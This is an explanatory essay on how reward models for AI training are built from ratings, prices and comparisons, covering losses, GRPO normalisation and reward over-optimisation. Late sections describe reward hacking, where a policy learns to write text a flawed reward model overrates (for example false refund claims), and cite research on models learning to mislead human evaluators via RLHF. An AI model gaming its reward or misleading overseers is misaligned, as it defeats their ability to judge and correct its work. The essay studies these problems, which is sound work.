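In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models, scored each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to it. The model a person scored highest was also the one they would pay most for 72% of the time. Compared with a generic model, a model trained on the user's own preferences averaged 5.8 points and 43 cents higher, one trained on everyone's preferences averaged 4.3 points and 33 cents higher, and one given a description of the user in its prompt averaged 3.6 points and 22 cents lower. That is about 13 points per dollar for the first two differences and about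 16 for the third, so the two measures nearly agree on the relative sizes of the differences as well as their order. This makes the prices more credible, but it also suggests that the difference between two scores might have worked just as well as the prices.

Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, found no such agreement. He asked 117 people to rate texts from four models and bid up to $15 for access to the one they chose. The bids averaged $6.70 but varied widely, and 13% of people bid nothing. People who rated their chosen model's style more highly did not bid detectably more. But each bid came from a different person, so differences in how much people value money or AI could easily hide the effect of style. Whitfill and Slocum avoid much of this problem because each of their labellers priced thousands of differences.

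Dividing each labeller's prices by their spread can remove real differences. If one labeller handles safety questions and another handles thank-you notes, the first labeller's prices should vary more, and dividing by the spread makes dangerous errors look no more important than clumsy thank-you notes.

The price a labeller puts on a correct answer may also not reflect how much a wrong one would harm other people. She might pay $2 out of curiosity for a correct answer about kettles, when a wrong answer could injure a customer. If she doesn't notice the error, she won't pay anything to fix it. *LifeVal* (2026), which evaluates AI models on everyday consumer tasks, compared people's stated prices for AI help with measures such as household spending and the wages of professionals who do the same work. Those measures accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the prices. The measures are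 imperfect too, but the result is a reason not to treat a stated price as the value of a task.

Even perfect prices wouldn't show whether a draft is acceptable, because they measure only the differences between drafts. The shop could fill both gaps by asking the supervisor how much they would pay to send a draft instead of passing the question to a colleague. A negative price would mean the shop shouldn't send the draft, and its size would show how much is at stake.

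### Grades of preference

Asking for a grade such as "slightly better" or "much better" is a common compromise. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models a "strong" preference as one where the difference in value exceeds some threshold, and argues that people find this easier to report than a number. Developers then have to decide what each grade should do to the loss. If $g$ is the reward of the preferred reply minus that of the other, and $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", two common losses are

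$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(g - m), \qquad L_{\text{weight}} = -m \ln \sigma(g)$$

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, introduced the margin, $m$. The margin makes the gap between the two rewards count as smaller than it is, so training pushes them apart for longer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) moved $m$ outside the logarithm, which has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. For a model that starts with no preference, the push on each reward is as follows.

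| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairwise loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The difference matters most when people disagree. Suppose seven supervisors call A slightly better than B, and three call B much better than A. If "much better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better", B should win by 9 to 7. The ordinary loss doesn't use the grades and puts A ahead by 0.85. The weighted loss puts B ahead by 0.25. The margin loss puts A ahead by 1.31, further than the ordinary loss does, because no single judgment can push with a strength of more than 1. The judgments of the three supervisors with strong views are already close to that limit, so the margin mostly strengthens the push from the other seven.

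Datasets usually don't show such conflicts. For their 2024 data, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them, and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discarding the judgments that disagree was bound to raise agreement, so 0.49 is the better guide to how consistently people grade. Conflicts between similar pairs remain, and the reward model has to reconcile them.

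Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose the values of $m$ by hand, with no theory of how people pick a grade. Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It places thresholds along the scale of reward gaps and learns their positions together with the reward model. If $s = r_A - r_B$, and a grade covers the range between thresholds $a$ and $b$, its probability is

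$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

Suppose "slightly better" starts when A's reward exceeds B's by 0.5, "better" at a gap of 1.5 and "much better" at 3, with matching negative thresholds for B. If the gap is 2, supervisors call A much better 27% of the time, better 35%, slightly better 20% and about equal 11%, and they prefer B the remaining 8%. Training maximises the probability of the grade that the supervisor chose. For "better", that probability peaks at a gap of 2.25, halfway between the two thresholds, so training on that grade narrows larger gaps as well as widening smaller ones.

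The thresholds need a penalty that keeps them small. If the model puts every training pair in the right range, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so without a penalty they would grow without limit. The same problem occurs when a reply wins every comparison.

On 448 new pairs, this method predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues compare this with models trained on the simpler losses, to which they fitted thresholds afterwards. The best of those came within one grade only 49% of the time. That is a very weak baseline, because a model that called every pair equal would be within one grade about 55% of the time, going by the proportions that Wang and colleagues report for the 2024 dataset. The method does predict strength, but less impressively than the comparison suggests.

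Learned thresholds are useful when groups of annotators use the grades differently. In the 2025 Nvidia data, annotators from one contractor most often gave grades near "better", while those from another mostly gave grades near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained people differently, although the second group also had easier prompts. A developer could learn separate thresholds for each group.

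However, the thresholds don't measure importance any better than win rates do. The model learns their spacing from how consistently people apply the grades, so the scale is still measured in units of noise in people's judgments. The top grade also has no upper limit, so a supervisor may call both a corrected return limit and a corrected drug dose "much better", and her answers wouldn't show that the second matters a hundred times more.

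### A rating as a comparison with a threshold

The option to reject both drafts and the learned thresholds both compare a reply with a standard. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, use this idea to combine ratings and comparisons in one model, called SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings). Each item $a$ has a hidden score $\theta_a$, and there is one threshold $\theta_0$ for all of them. The probability of a comparison result $r$ between items $b$ and $c$, and of a rating $t$ for item $a$, are

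$$P(r) \propto f(r)\,e^{r(\theta_b - \theta_c)}, \qquad P(t) \propto g(t)\,e^{t(\theta_a - \theta_0)}$$

Here $f$ describes how often people would give each answer if the two items were equally good, and $g$ describes how often they would give each rating to an item exactly at the threshold. The formulas have the same form, so a rating is a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality. If the only possible ratings are "fit to send" and "unfit", this is the Bradley-Terry model with the threshold in place of the second item.

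When comparisons leave the items in separate groups, rating one item from each group puts all the items on one scale, because the ratings refer to the same threshold. The ratings also show which items are above it. Anchors served a similar purpose in the study of Chinese paintings, but SCoRa learns the threshold from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Unlike Rho and Lee's standard, SCoRa's threshold is the same for every prompt, so the shop would have to make sure "fit to send" means the same thing for all questions.

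Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa on 100 simulated items with a fixed budget for questions. When a rating and a comparison used the same amount of the budget and the items to judge were chosen at random, the kind of question made little difference, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

They then made comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings and gave a few items extreme scores. They also gave the best items far more weight when measuring accuracy, as a recommendation system might. The ratings came first, and SCoRa used them to choose which items to compare, favouring those that already looked good. A mixture now beat either kind of question alone. In the clearest case, accuracy (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.6 with one kind of question and above 0.9 with both. The exact split made little difference as long as each kind received at least 10% of the budget.

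Ratings take little effort and quickly separate good items from bad, but they distinguish poorly between items that are all far above the threshold. Comparisons distinguish between those items better, and rating first avoids wasting comparisons on bad items. For the shop, this would mean marking every draft fit or unfit and comparing only the promising ones.

The simulation probably overstates the benefit. SCoRa uses ratings to choose which pairs to compare, so the version that used only comparisons had to choose them at random. The benefit was also clearest with a budget large enough for 1,000 ratings of each item, while a shop might get one or two. Most importantly, the simulated ratings and comparisons both depended on the same hidden scores. Real people sometimes rate one reply higher and then choose the other, so combining their ratings and comparisons would average two slightly different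 ideas of quality.

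## Training reward models on scores and on pairs

The third premise is that reward models trained on comparisons lead to better outputs. The translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues is early evidence against this, because their score-trained reward model improved the translation system slightly more than their comparison-trained one. But the cause of such a result is hard to identify, because "training on comparisons" can refer to three different choices.

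The shop has to decide whether its supervisors score drafts or compare them, whether to train the reward model with a pointwise or a pairwise loss, and whether the finished model scores one draft at a time or picks the better of two. Either loss can work with either kind of judgment. Scores for two drafts can be turned into a pair, and Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the winners and losers of comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons with a pairwise loss, but it scores one reply at a time. An experiment that changes all three choices at once can't show which of them mattered.

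### The same replies, scored and compared

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected both scores and preferences on the same replies, which no public dataset had offered before. Each annotator read a prompt with two replies, scored both on five qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The team trained all the reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. A model succeeds on a prompt if it rates the better reply higher.

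| Human judgments | Loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with grades | Margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with grades | Scaled by grade | 92.7 |
| Scores, then comparisons with grades | Squared error, then scaled | 93.7 |
| Scores, then pairs derived from those scores | Squared error, then scaled | 92.9 |
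| Comparisons with grades, then scores | Scaled, then squared error | 92.2 |

Reward models trained on scores beat those trained on plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but most of that gap closed once the loss used the grades well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information the annotators gave. That seems right, though with 2,985 test items, a score of 93 has a standard error of about half a point, so the test couldn't have detected a small difference. The team also tried several learning rates and checkpoints for each model and reported the version with the best RewardBench score, which inflates all the results.

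The best model in the table was trained on scores first and comparisons second. The comparisons seem to have added information that the scores lacked, because the second stage didn't help when the team replaced the comparisons with pairs derived from the scores. One likely reason is that a five-point scale produces many ties. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Otherwise, the graded preferences closely matched the differences in scores, with a correlation of 0.90.

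Training on pairs first and then on scores did worse than training on scores alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the Bradley-Terry model's rewards ranged from about −35 to 5, so its errors were very large when it began training to predict scores from 0 to 4.

The two formats were more alike here than they would be in many projects. Annotators saw both replies when they scored them, so the scores were already partly relative, and they compared the replies straight afterwards. The amounts of data also differed, since the comparison models trained on only 6,766 pairs from a dataset of about 10,000 prompts after the team dropped ties and pairs with wide disagreement.

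RewardBench measures whether a reward model recognises the better reply, but a reward model that does this well may not train a better policy. The study's most relevant test of outputs used DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of a version of GPT-4, the policy trained on real comparisons won 40.4% of the time and the policy trained on pairs derived from scores won 32.6%. On Arena-Hard the figures were 52.8% and 47.7%, both below the untrained policy's 55.7%. Both policies were trained with the same loss, so the results are good evidence that a developer who plans to train on pairs should ask for comparisons instead of converting scores, but they aren't evidence against training a reward model on the scores themselves. The team did train one policy with a score-based reward model, and it did worse than the policy trained with their best reward model,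 but the score-based model was an older one that scored only 88.8 on RewardBench.

Good reward models score near 94 on RewardBench, which leaves little room to tell them apart, so researchers have moved to harder tests. RewardBench's makers released RewardBench 2 in 2025, which requires the model to pick the best of four replies. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses RM-Bench and JudgeBench for text, and *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses Multimodal RewardBench 2 for images.

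### Removing what a prompt's replies share

A shop that already has numerical scores can still use a pairwise loss, by training the reward model to predict the difference between two scores for the same question. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, studied when this helps. Their comparison isolates the loss, because the scores are the same either way and the finished model always reads one reply at a time. If $f$ is the model's reward and $s$ and $s'$ are the scores of replies $y$ and $y'$, the two losses are

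$$L_{\text{point}} = (f(x,y) - s)^2, \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = \big([f(x,y) - f(x,y')] - [s - s']\big)^2$$

They assume that each score has three parts:

$$s = f^*(x,y) + b(x) + \text{noise}$$

The model can learn $f^*$. The term $b(x)$ is a disturbance that affects all replies to a prompt equally, for example, when supervisors give low scores to every reply to a difficult question.

For example, suppose a reward model only counts the steps of instructions in a reply, and each extra step really does add one point. The shop has scores for two replies to an easy question and two to a hard one.

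| Question | Steps in the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 8 |
| Easy | 2 | 9 |
| Hard | 4 | 3 |
| Hard | 5 | 4 |

The straight line that best fits these four scores slopes downwards by 1.4 points per step, because the long replies all belong to the hard question. A reward model trained with the pointwise loss would therefore score the worse reply higher on both questions. The pairwise loss uses only the differences within each question, $9-8$ and $4-3$, and correctly gives each extra step a value of one point. For replies of the same length, the hard question lowers the score by 8 points, but this cancels in the differences because both replies in a pair answer the same question.

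Now suppose the two questions are equally hard and each score has a random error of about 1 point. The pointwise loss can use the contrast between replies with one step and replies with five, so its estimate of a step's value is typically off by 0.32. The pairwise loss can use only replies that are one step apart, so its estimate is typically off by 1. If the questions differ in difficulty, each point of difference shifts the pointwise estimate by 0.3. In this example, the pairwise loss is more accurate on average only if the difference is more than about 3.2 points.

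The theorems generalise this trade-off. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error bound for the pointwise loss includes a term that comes from the disturbance, and no amount of data removes this term. The bound for the pairwise loss has no such term, but it can be worse in other ways if replies to the same prompt rarely differ in the features that matter. Lee and colleagues conclude that neither loss is always better. A real reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn which questions are hard, and only the part of the disturbance it fails to learn causes error.

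The first test of this was a simulation with 200 prompts and 8 replies to each. Without a disturbance, the pointwise loss led to better choices in all eight runs at every setting where replies to the same prompt could differ in true quality. When only 2% of the replies were of the rarer kind, which made informative pairs scarce, the pointwise loss started ahead but fell behind as the disturbance grew.

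The second experiment used 1,000 real prompts, 1,000 replies to each from a small Llama model, and scores from three existing reward models. Lee and colleagues trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and had them choose replies to the other 200. With at least 64 scored replies per training prompt, the pairwise loss did better than the pointwise loss for all three sources of scores. With 512, the gap between the chosen replies and the best available ones was 10%, 13% and 24% smaller with the pairwise loss. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage. Developers would not pay people to score 64 replies to one prompt, so this result matters mainly when a model provides the scores. If that model learned from comparisons, its rewards also contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which differencing removes.

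Earlier experiments had been just as mixed. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which pairwise losses did better at mathematical reasoning and at judging speech quality, and studies of Atari games and ranking problems in which neither loss was consistently better. Their own theory covers squared differences, and they leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss.

Using all the pairs doesn't require much extra computing. If $u_j$ is the model's error on reply $j$, meaning its prediction minus the score, then for $n$ replies to one prompt

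$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{j<k}(u_j-u_k)^2 = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{j}(u_j-\bar{u})^2$$

The left side is the average pairwise loss. The right side depends only on how far each error is from the prompt's average error, $\bar{u}$. So when scores are available, training on their differences amounts to ordinary regression after subtracting each prompt's average.

Differencing removes whatever the two items in a pair share, and they can share something other than the prompt. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that reward models for generated images were bad at counting objects and checking their positions. The usual pairs have the same prompt and two different images, so a model can predict many preferences just from which image looks nicer. One widely used reward model, HPSv3, scored 12.9 points lower on tests of visual understanding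 than the general-purpose model it was built from.

Su and colleagues added pairs with one image and two descriptions, only one of them correct. Because the image is the same in both cases, its beauty can't favor either description, and the model has to check what the image shows. An image generator trained with the resulting reward model outperformed the alternatives by an average of 5.5% on prompts that specify objects and their arrangement. The shop could similarly pair one reply with two customers' questions, only one of which it answers.

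### Seeing one output or two

A reward model that compares two outputs directly can detect differences that separate scores might miss. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on generated videos of rare driving situations, such as a car spinning on the spot. They produced training pairs automatically by giving the video model less information about the scene, which made the vehicles look worse. They then trained two reward models on these pairs, both with the same image-recognition network and a pairwise loss. One scored each picture of a vehicle separately, and the other took both pictures as input. On new pairs, the first picked the better picture 91% of the time and the second 95% of the time.

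However, part of the four-point gap may come from a limit that ordinary reward models don't have. The model that scored separately could only give scores between 0 and 1, so the largest possible difference was 1, which the logistic function turns into a probability of only 73%. Even for a very obvious pair, the loss would keep pushing the scores towards 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the video model with each reward model. Judging by eye from examples, they found that vehicles looked better with the reward model that took both pictures as input. The rewards also differed in form, since one run used raw scores and the other used each video's share of wins against 15 others.

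Wang and colleagues found the opposite for text. Their reward models that read both replies and named the better one in words, instead of computing a reward, scored at most 90.0 on RewardBench, below every model in the table above. The version that first wrote a justification scored 88.1, slightly below the one that only named the winner. Wang and colleagues suspect that the task is harder, but they also note that they had fewer than 7,000 training examples, written in no fixed form.

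Wang, Zhu and colleagues had more data, about 40,500 comparisons with written explanations. They trained an ordinary reward model on the preferences alone and a second model that reads two replies, reasons in writing and names the better one. The second model was clearly better at choosing between replies on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but its advantage almost disappeared when they used the models to train policies. With the smaller pair of reward models, the policy trained with the second model had a win rate of 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.5% for the policy trained with the ordinary one.

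They trace the problem to how developers turn comparisons into rewards. Reinforcement learning needs one number per reply, so the usual method compares each new reply with a single reference reply and uses the probability that the new reply wins as the reward. A model that reasons before giving a verdict tends to assign that verdict a probability close to 1. If replies A and B both beat the reference, both get a reward close to 1, even if A is much better.

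Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead compared the policy's replies to a prompt with each other and counted each reply's wins. This raised the win rate to 36.4%, or 37.8% when they repeated every comparison eight times and took the majority verdict. They describe this as a mismatch between ranking and scoring, but the "score" in their experiment was also the result of a comparison, so the result doesn't show that ranking beats independent scores. Counting wins also used several comparisons per reply where the usual method used one, and some of the improvement probably comes from the extra comparisons.

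### When developers tested both formats in 2026

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared independent scores with pairwise judgments from the same AI judge. For each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote eight replies, and the judge assessed them on three to five criteria, such as correctness and clarity. In the pairwise version, the judge compared every pair of replies on each criterion, which gave each reply a win rate per criterion. In the scoring version, it scored each reply separately. Both versions then combined the results into a reward in the same way. The pairwise version averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for the scoring version.

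| Benchmark | Pairwise judgments | Independent scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 13.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 41.2 | 36.9 | 4.3 |
| WildBench | 61.8 | 60.4 | 1.4 |
| WritingBench | 63.7 | 61.8 | 1.9 |

More than four-fifths of the advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which compare a model's replies with those of another model. The same judge supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmarks, so the pairwise policy may have learned, in part, to write replies that this judge picks in side-by-side comparisons. The smaller gains on the other two benchmarks are probably a better guide to how much the replies improved.

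How the judgments were combined also mattered. Shen and colleagues reward a reply for being close to the best results in its group and far from the worst, across all the criteria. When they instead used a simple weighted average of the same pairwise win rates, the benchmark average fell from 63.0 to 59.8, leaving an advantage over scores of about 2 points instead of 5.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. They trained one reward model on scores from 1 to 5 and another on comparisons, then used each to train Alibaba's image generator. Judging from sample images, they found that the score-trained reward model led to finer textures and fewer visible errors, and they used scores for the rest of the project.

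The report describes the experiment as isolating the effect of the training method, but other things changed too. Annotators who gave scores assessed an image's quality and realism. Annotators who compared images had to put faithfulness to the prompt first, then distortions, then texture, and beauty last. The scores therefore reflected the qualities the team looked for in the results more directly than the comparisons did. The reward models also learned from different images and with different losses, and the report gives no figures for the comparison. The experiment is a reasonable basis for a design decision but weak evidence about scores and comparisons in general.

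Bai and colleagues trained a reward model with both losses in turn. The model assesses one image at a time by listing criteria that suit the prompt, checking the image against them and giving a score. After training on about 48,000 scored examples, its accuracy on the image-generation pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose from 59.4% to 65.8%, with ties excluded. Training on about 4,000 pairs then raised it to 67.9%. The team ordered those pairs by reward, without asking people for new comparisons, so the second gain must come from the loss or from more training.

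In the pairwise stage, Bai and colleagues first rewarded the model for a larger gap between the two scores, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. The model learned to push scores towards the ends of the scale, which kept the order right but left few distinctions among good images. They then gave full credit once an image's score was on the right side of the other image's average by a small margin, which removed the incentive for extreme scores. Together with the results of Wang and colleagues, this suggests that training on scores first and pairs second is a sensible default for a developer who can do both.

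### The cost of comparing every pair

People usually judge the training data once, but a reward model has to judge new outputs throughout reinforcement learning. If the policy writes 16 replies to a prompt, a reward model that scores one reply at a time makes 16 judgments, even if it was trained on comparisons. A reward model that compares two replies at a time needs $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ judgments to cover every pair, or 240 if it compares each pair in both orders.

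| Method | Judgments for 16 replies |
|---|---|
| Score each reply | 16 |
| Compare each reply with one random other | 16 |
| Compare each reply with 4 fixed anchors | 64 |
| Compare every pair | 120 |
| Compare every pair on 4 criteria separately | 480 |

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the random method for creative writing. They argue that "8 out of 10" means little for a poem without something to compare it with, but they report no test of scores against comparisons. The method takes little compute, but its results depend heavily on luck. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the fourth-best reply in a group of eight beats a random other reply only 57% of the time, and any reply that draws the best one as its opponent loses.

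Anchors give every reply the same opponents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues generate them from a fixed version of the policy and count how many each new reply beats. They present this as a way to save comparisons, but it does so only if there are fewer than half as many anchors as replies. They report substantial gains with 8 or 16 anchors, in groups of 8 or 16 replies. With 16 replies, even 8 anchors require 128 comparisons, while comparing every pair requires 120. In groups of this size, the main advantage of anchors is that they provide a stable standard.

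Putting several questions into one request saves more. Shen and colleagues' judge needed 112 requests for each group of eight replies when it compared every pair on each criterion separately. Judging all the criteria at once took 28 requests and about a quarter as many tokens, and the benchmark average fell only from 63.0 to 62.2. This version still used about seven times as many tokens as two methods based on scores, which averaged 57.4 and 56.1. Shen and colleagues didn't test how well scoring would do with the same amount of compute, for example with a larger judge or several scores per reply.

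### Why the policy never learns a prompt's overall level

The main argument for scores is that they show how good an output is, but common reinforcement learning methods discard that information. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The studies by Shen, Wei and Xu and their colleagues all use GRPO or a close variant.

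Suppose the policy writes three drafts about washing the electrical base of a kettle, all of them dangerous, and three good drafts about descaling.

| Question | Scores | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing the base | 1, 1, 2 | −0.33, −0.33, 0.67 | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 |
| Descaling | 4, 4, 5 | −0.33, −0.33, 0.67 | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 |

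The update encourages the least dangerous draft about the base as strongly as the best draft about descaling. Comparisons would have led to the same result. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences, since scores of 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 would produce the same final numbers. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division, so large differences still count for more than small ones.

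Subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy. It does no harm in itself, because a policy only chooses among replies to the same prompt. The level of a score can still affect the policy if it changes the differences within a group. For example, if one of the drafts about the base had been "I'll pass this to a colleague", a supervisor could have given it a 4, and training would have favoured it over the dangerous drafts.

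This makes the explanation Xu and colleagues give for their result less convincing. They credit scores with showing how good an image is on a fixed scale, but their training subtracts each group's average reward before updating the generator. If scores did lead to better images, they must have done so by making the reward model better at telling apart images made from the same prompt. That could happen because overall levels can help a model learn which features matter, as the example with equally hard questions showed.

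Purely relative rewards also make it hard to see whether training is working. If each reply's reward is its share of wins within its group, and ties count as half a win, the average reward is always one half, however much the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues therefore separately compared new videos with the original model's every five training steps.

The absolute level of a reward is still useful outside the update, for example when the shop selects drafts for supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues recommend reward models trained on scores for this, because their outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4 and keep the annotators' meaning. A cut-off of 3 then means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. By contrast, their best model, which finished its training on comparisons, gave the RewardBench replies rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and a reply with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the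 better or the worse reply in its pair.

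## What supervisors can judge and what optimisation does to the signal

A reward model can learn only what its supervisors can judge. A supervisor has to know the right answer to give a label, and she has to write a better output to give a correction. She only has to recognise the better of two outputs to give a comparison. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, which is another argument for comparisons, but how much easier depends on the task.

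### A proof, a poem and a code change

Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Mathematical proofs are also often easier to check than to find. Finding one may take a new idea, while checking it means confirming that each step follows from the ones before. Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A long proof in ordinary prose is harder to judge, because one false step among hundreds can invalidate it. A supervisor who misses that step may prefer an elegant invalid proof to a clumsy valid one.

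Comparisons suit poems because the supervisor's own reaction is close to what the developer wants to know. A request for a poem has no right answer, and most readers couldn't write a better poem than the one they're shown, but they can say which of two poems they prefer. They can hardly be wrong about their own preference, even if other readers disagree.

Judging a code change of 2,000 lines can take almost as long as writing it, because the reviewer has to work out how it affects the rest of the program. A reviewer who compares two such changes has to read twice as much.

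Even short programs are hard to judge quickly. In a 2024 study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues had ten students with Python experience judge a language model's solutions to difficult programming problems. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write tests, but their verdicts were wrong 31% of the time. Other evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, and also saw the model's argument for one of the answers. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

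### How a policy can surpass its supervisor

A policy that imitates corrected replies learns to write roughly as well as the supervisor edits, or worse if she leaves edits half finished. Training on comparisons avoids this limit because her own writing never enters the data.

Suppose the quality of the policy's drafts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The better of two drafts is then, on average, 0.56 points above the mean. If the supervisor always picks the better one, and training makes the typical draft as good as the winners, the mean rises by 0.56 points. She then compares drafts from the improved policy, and the mean rises again. If the spread stayed the same, ten rounds would add 5.6 points, even if she could never have written a reply that good herself.

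This works only while she can tell which draft is better. If she picks the better one with probability $q$, however large or small the difference, the gain per round is

$$0.56\,(2q - 1)$$

At 75% accuracy the gain is 0.28 points, and at 50% it is zero. As the drafts improve, their remaining faults may become harder to see, in which case her accuracy falls towards 50% and progress stops.

Training can also reverse earlier progress. A supervisor who can't judge whether a reply is correct may go by its confident tone. If she prefers a confident wrong reply to a hesitant correct one 60% of the time, her accuracy on those pairs is only 40%, and training on her preferences makes the replies worse.

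### Selection finds the overrated outputs

Errors in a model do more harm when optimisation can exploit them. The shop's predictor normally receives drafts that nobody has selected to fool it. A reward model scores the outputs of a policy that is learning to get high rewards, and one way for the policy to get them is to produce text the reward model overrates.

Choosing the best of several drafts has the same effect on a small scale. Suppose the true quality of the drafts again follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. Over all drafts, the errors average zero. But the draft with the highest score probably has both above-average quality and a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula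 for this case:

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

Here the variances are equal, so only half of a high score reflects quality. If the shop picks the best of 100 drafts, the winner's average score is 3.55, but its average true quality is only 1.77.

In this example, selecting from more drafts still always leads to better replies. That changes if the reward model makes rare but large errors. Suppose it ranks ordinary drafts perfectly, but one draft in 100 contains a false statement that the shop has already refunded the customer. The reward model scores these drafts 10, above all the others, while their true quality is −5.

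| Number of drafts | Score of the winner, random errors | True quality of the winner, random errors | Chance that a false refund wins | True quality of the winner, false refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | −2.25 |

With false refunds, the replies improve at first and then become much worse than if the shop had sent the first draft. A test on randomly chosen drafts would barely reveal the problem, since the reward model judges 99% of them correctly.

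### A predictor has the same problem when it becomes the reward

Absolute labels don't prevent this. Suppose the shop's predictor scores 10,000 ordinary drafts and gives 2,000 of them about a 1% chance of containing an error. Twenty of these contain one, so the predictor is well calibrated. But all twenty give the return limit as "two months", an error the predictor doesn't detect. It gives these drafts a 0.9% chance of error and the other 1,980 a 1.0% chance.

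If the shop rewards the policy for a low predicted chance of error, the best strategy is to write "two months" every time. Every reply would then contain an error, but the predicted chance of error would stay at 0.9%. GRPO can turn even the difference of 0.1 percentage points into a strong push, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group.

The predictor was calibrated only for the old policy's mix of drafts. Selection would be harmless if the predictor's probabilities were right for every recognisable kind of draft, but no test on ordinary drafts can establish that. A reward model trained on comparisons and a predictor trained on labels may therefore both become unreliable once a policy optimises against them.

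### How over-optimisation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, which they call over-optimisation. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised a policy against each of them.

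Whether they used reinforcement learning or picked the best of $n$ replies, the smaller model's reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward for the best of $n$ closely followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the drift penalty.) The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

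Gao and colleagues point out that independent random errors like those in the first example could not have made the gold reward fall. At least some of the errors must have been more like the false refunds. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from that policy and acted much like stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Removing the separate reward model, as DPO and related methods do, doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar rise and fall for these methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the measure of true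 quality.

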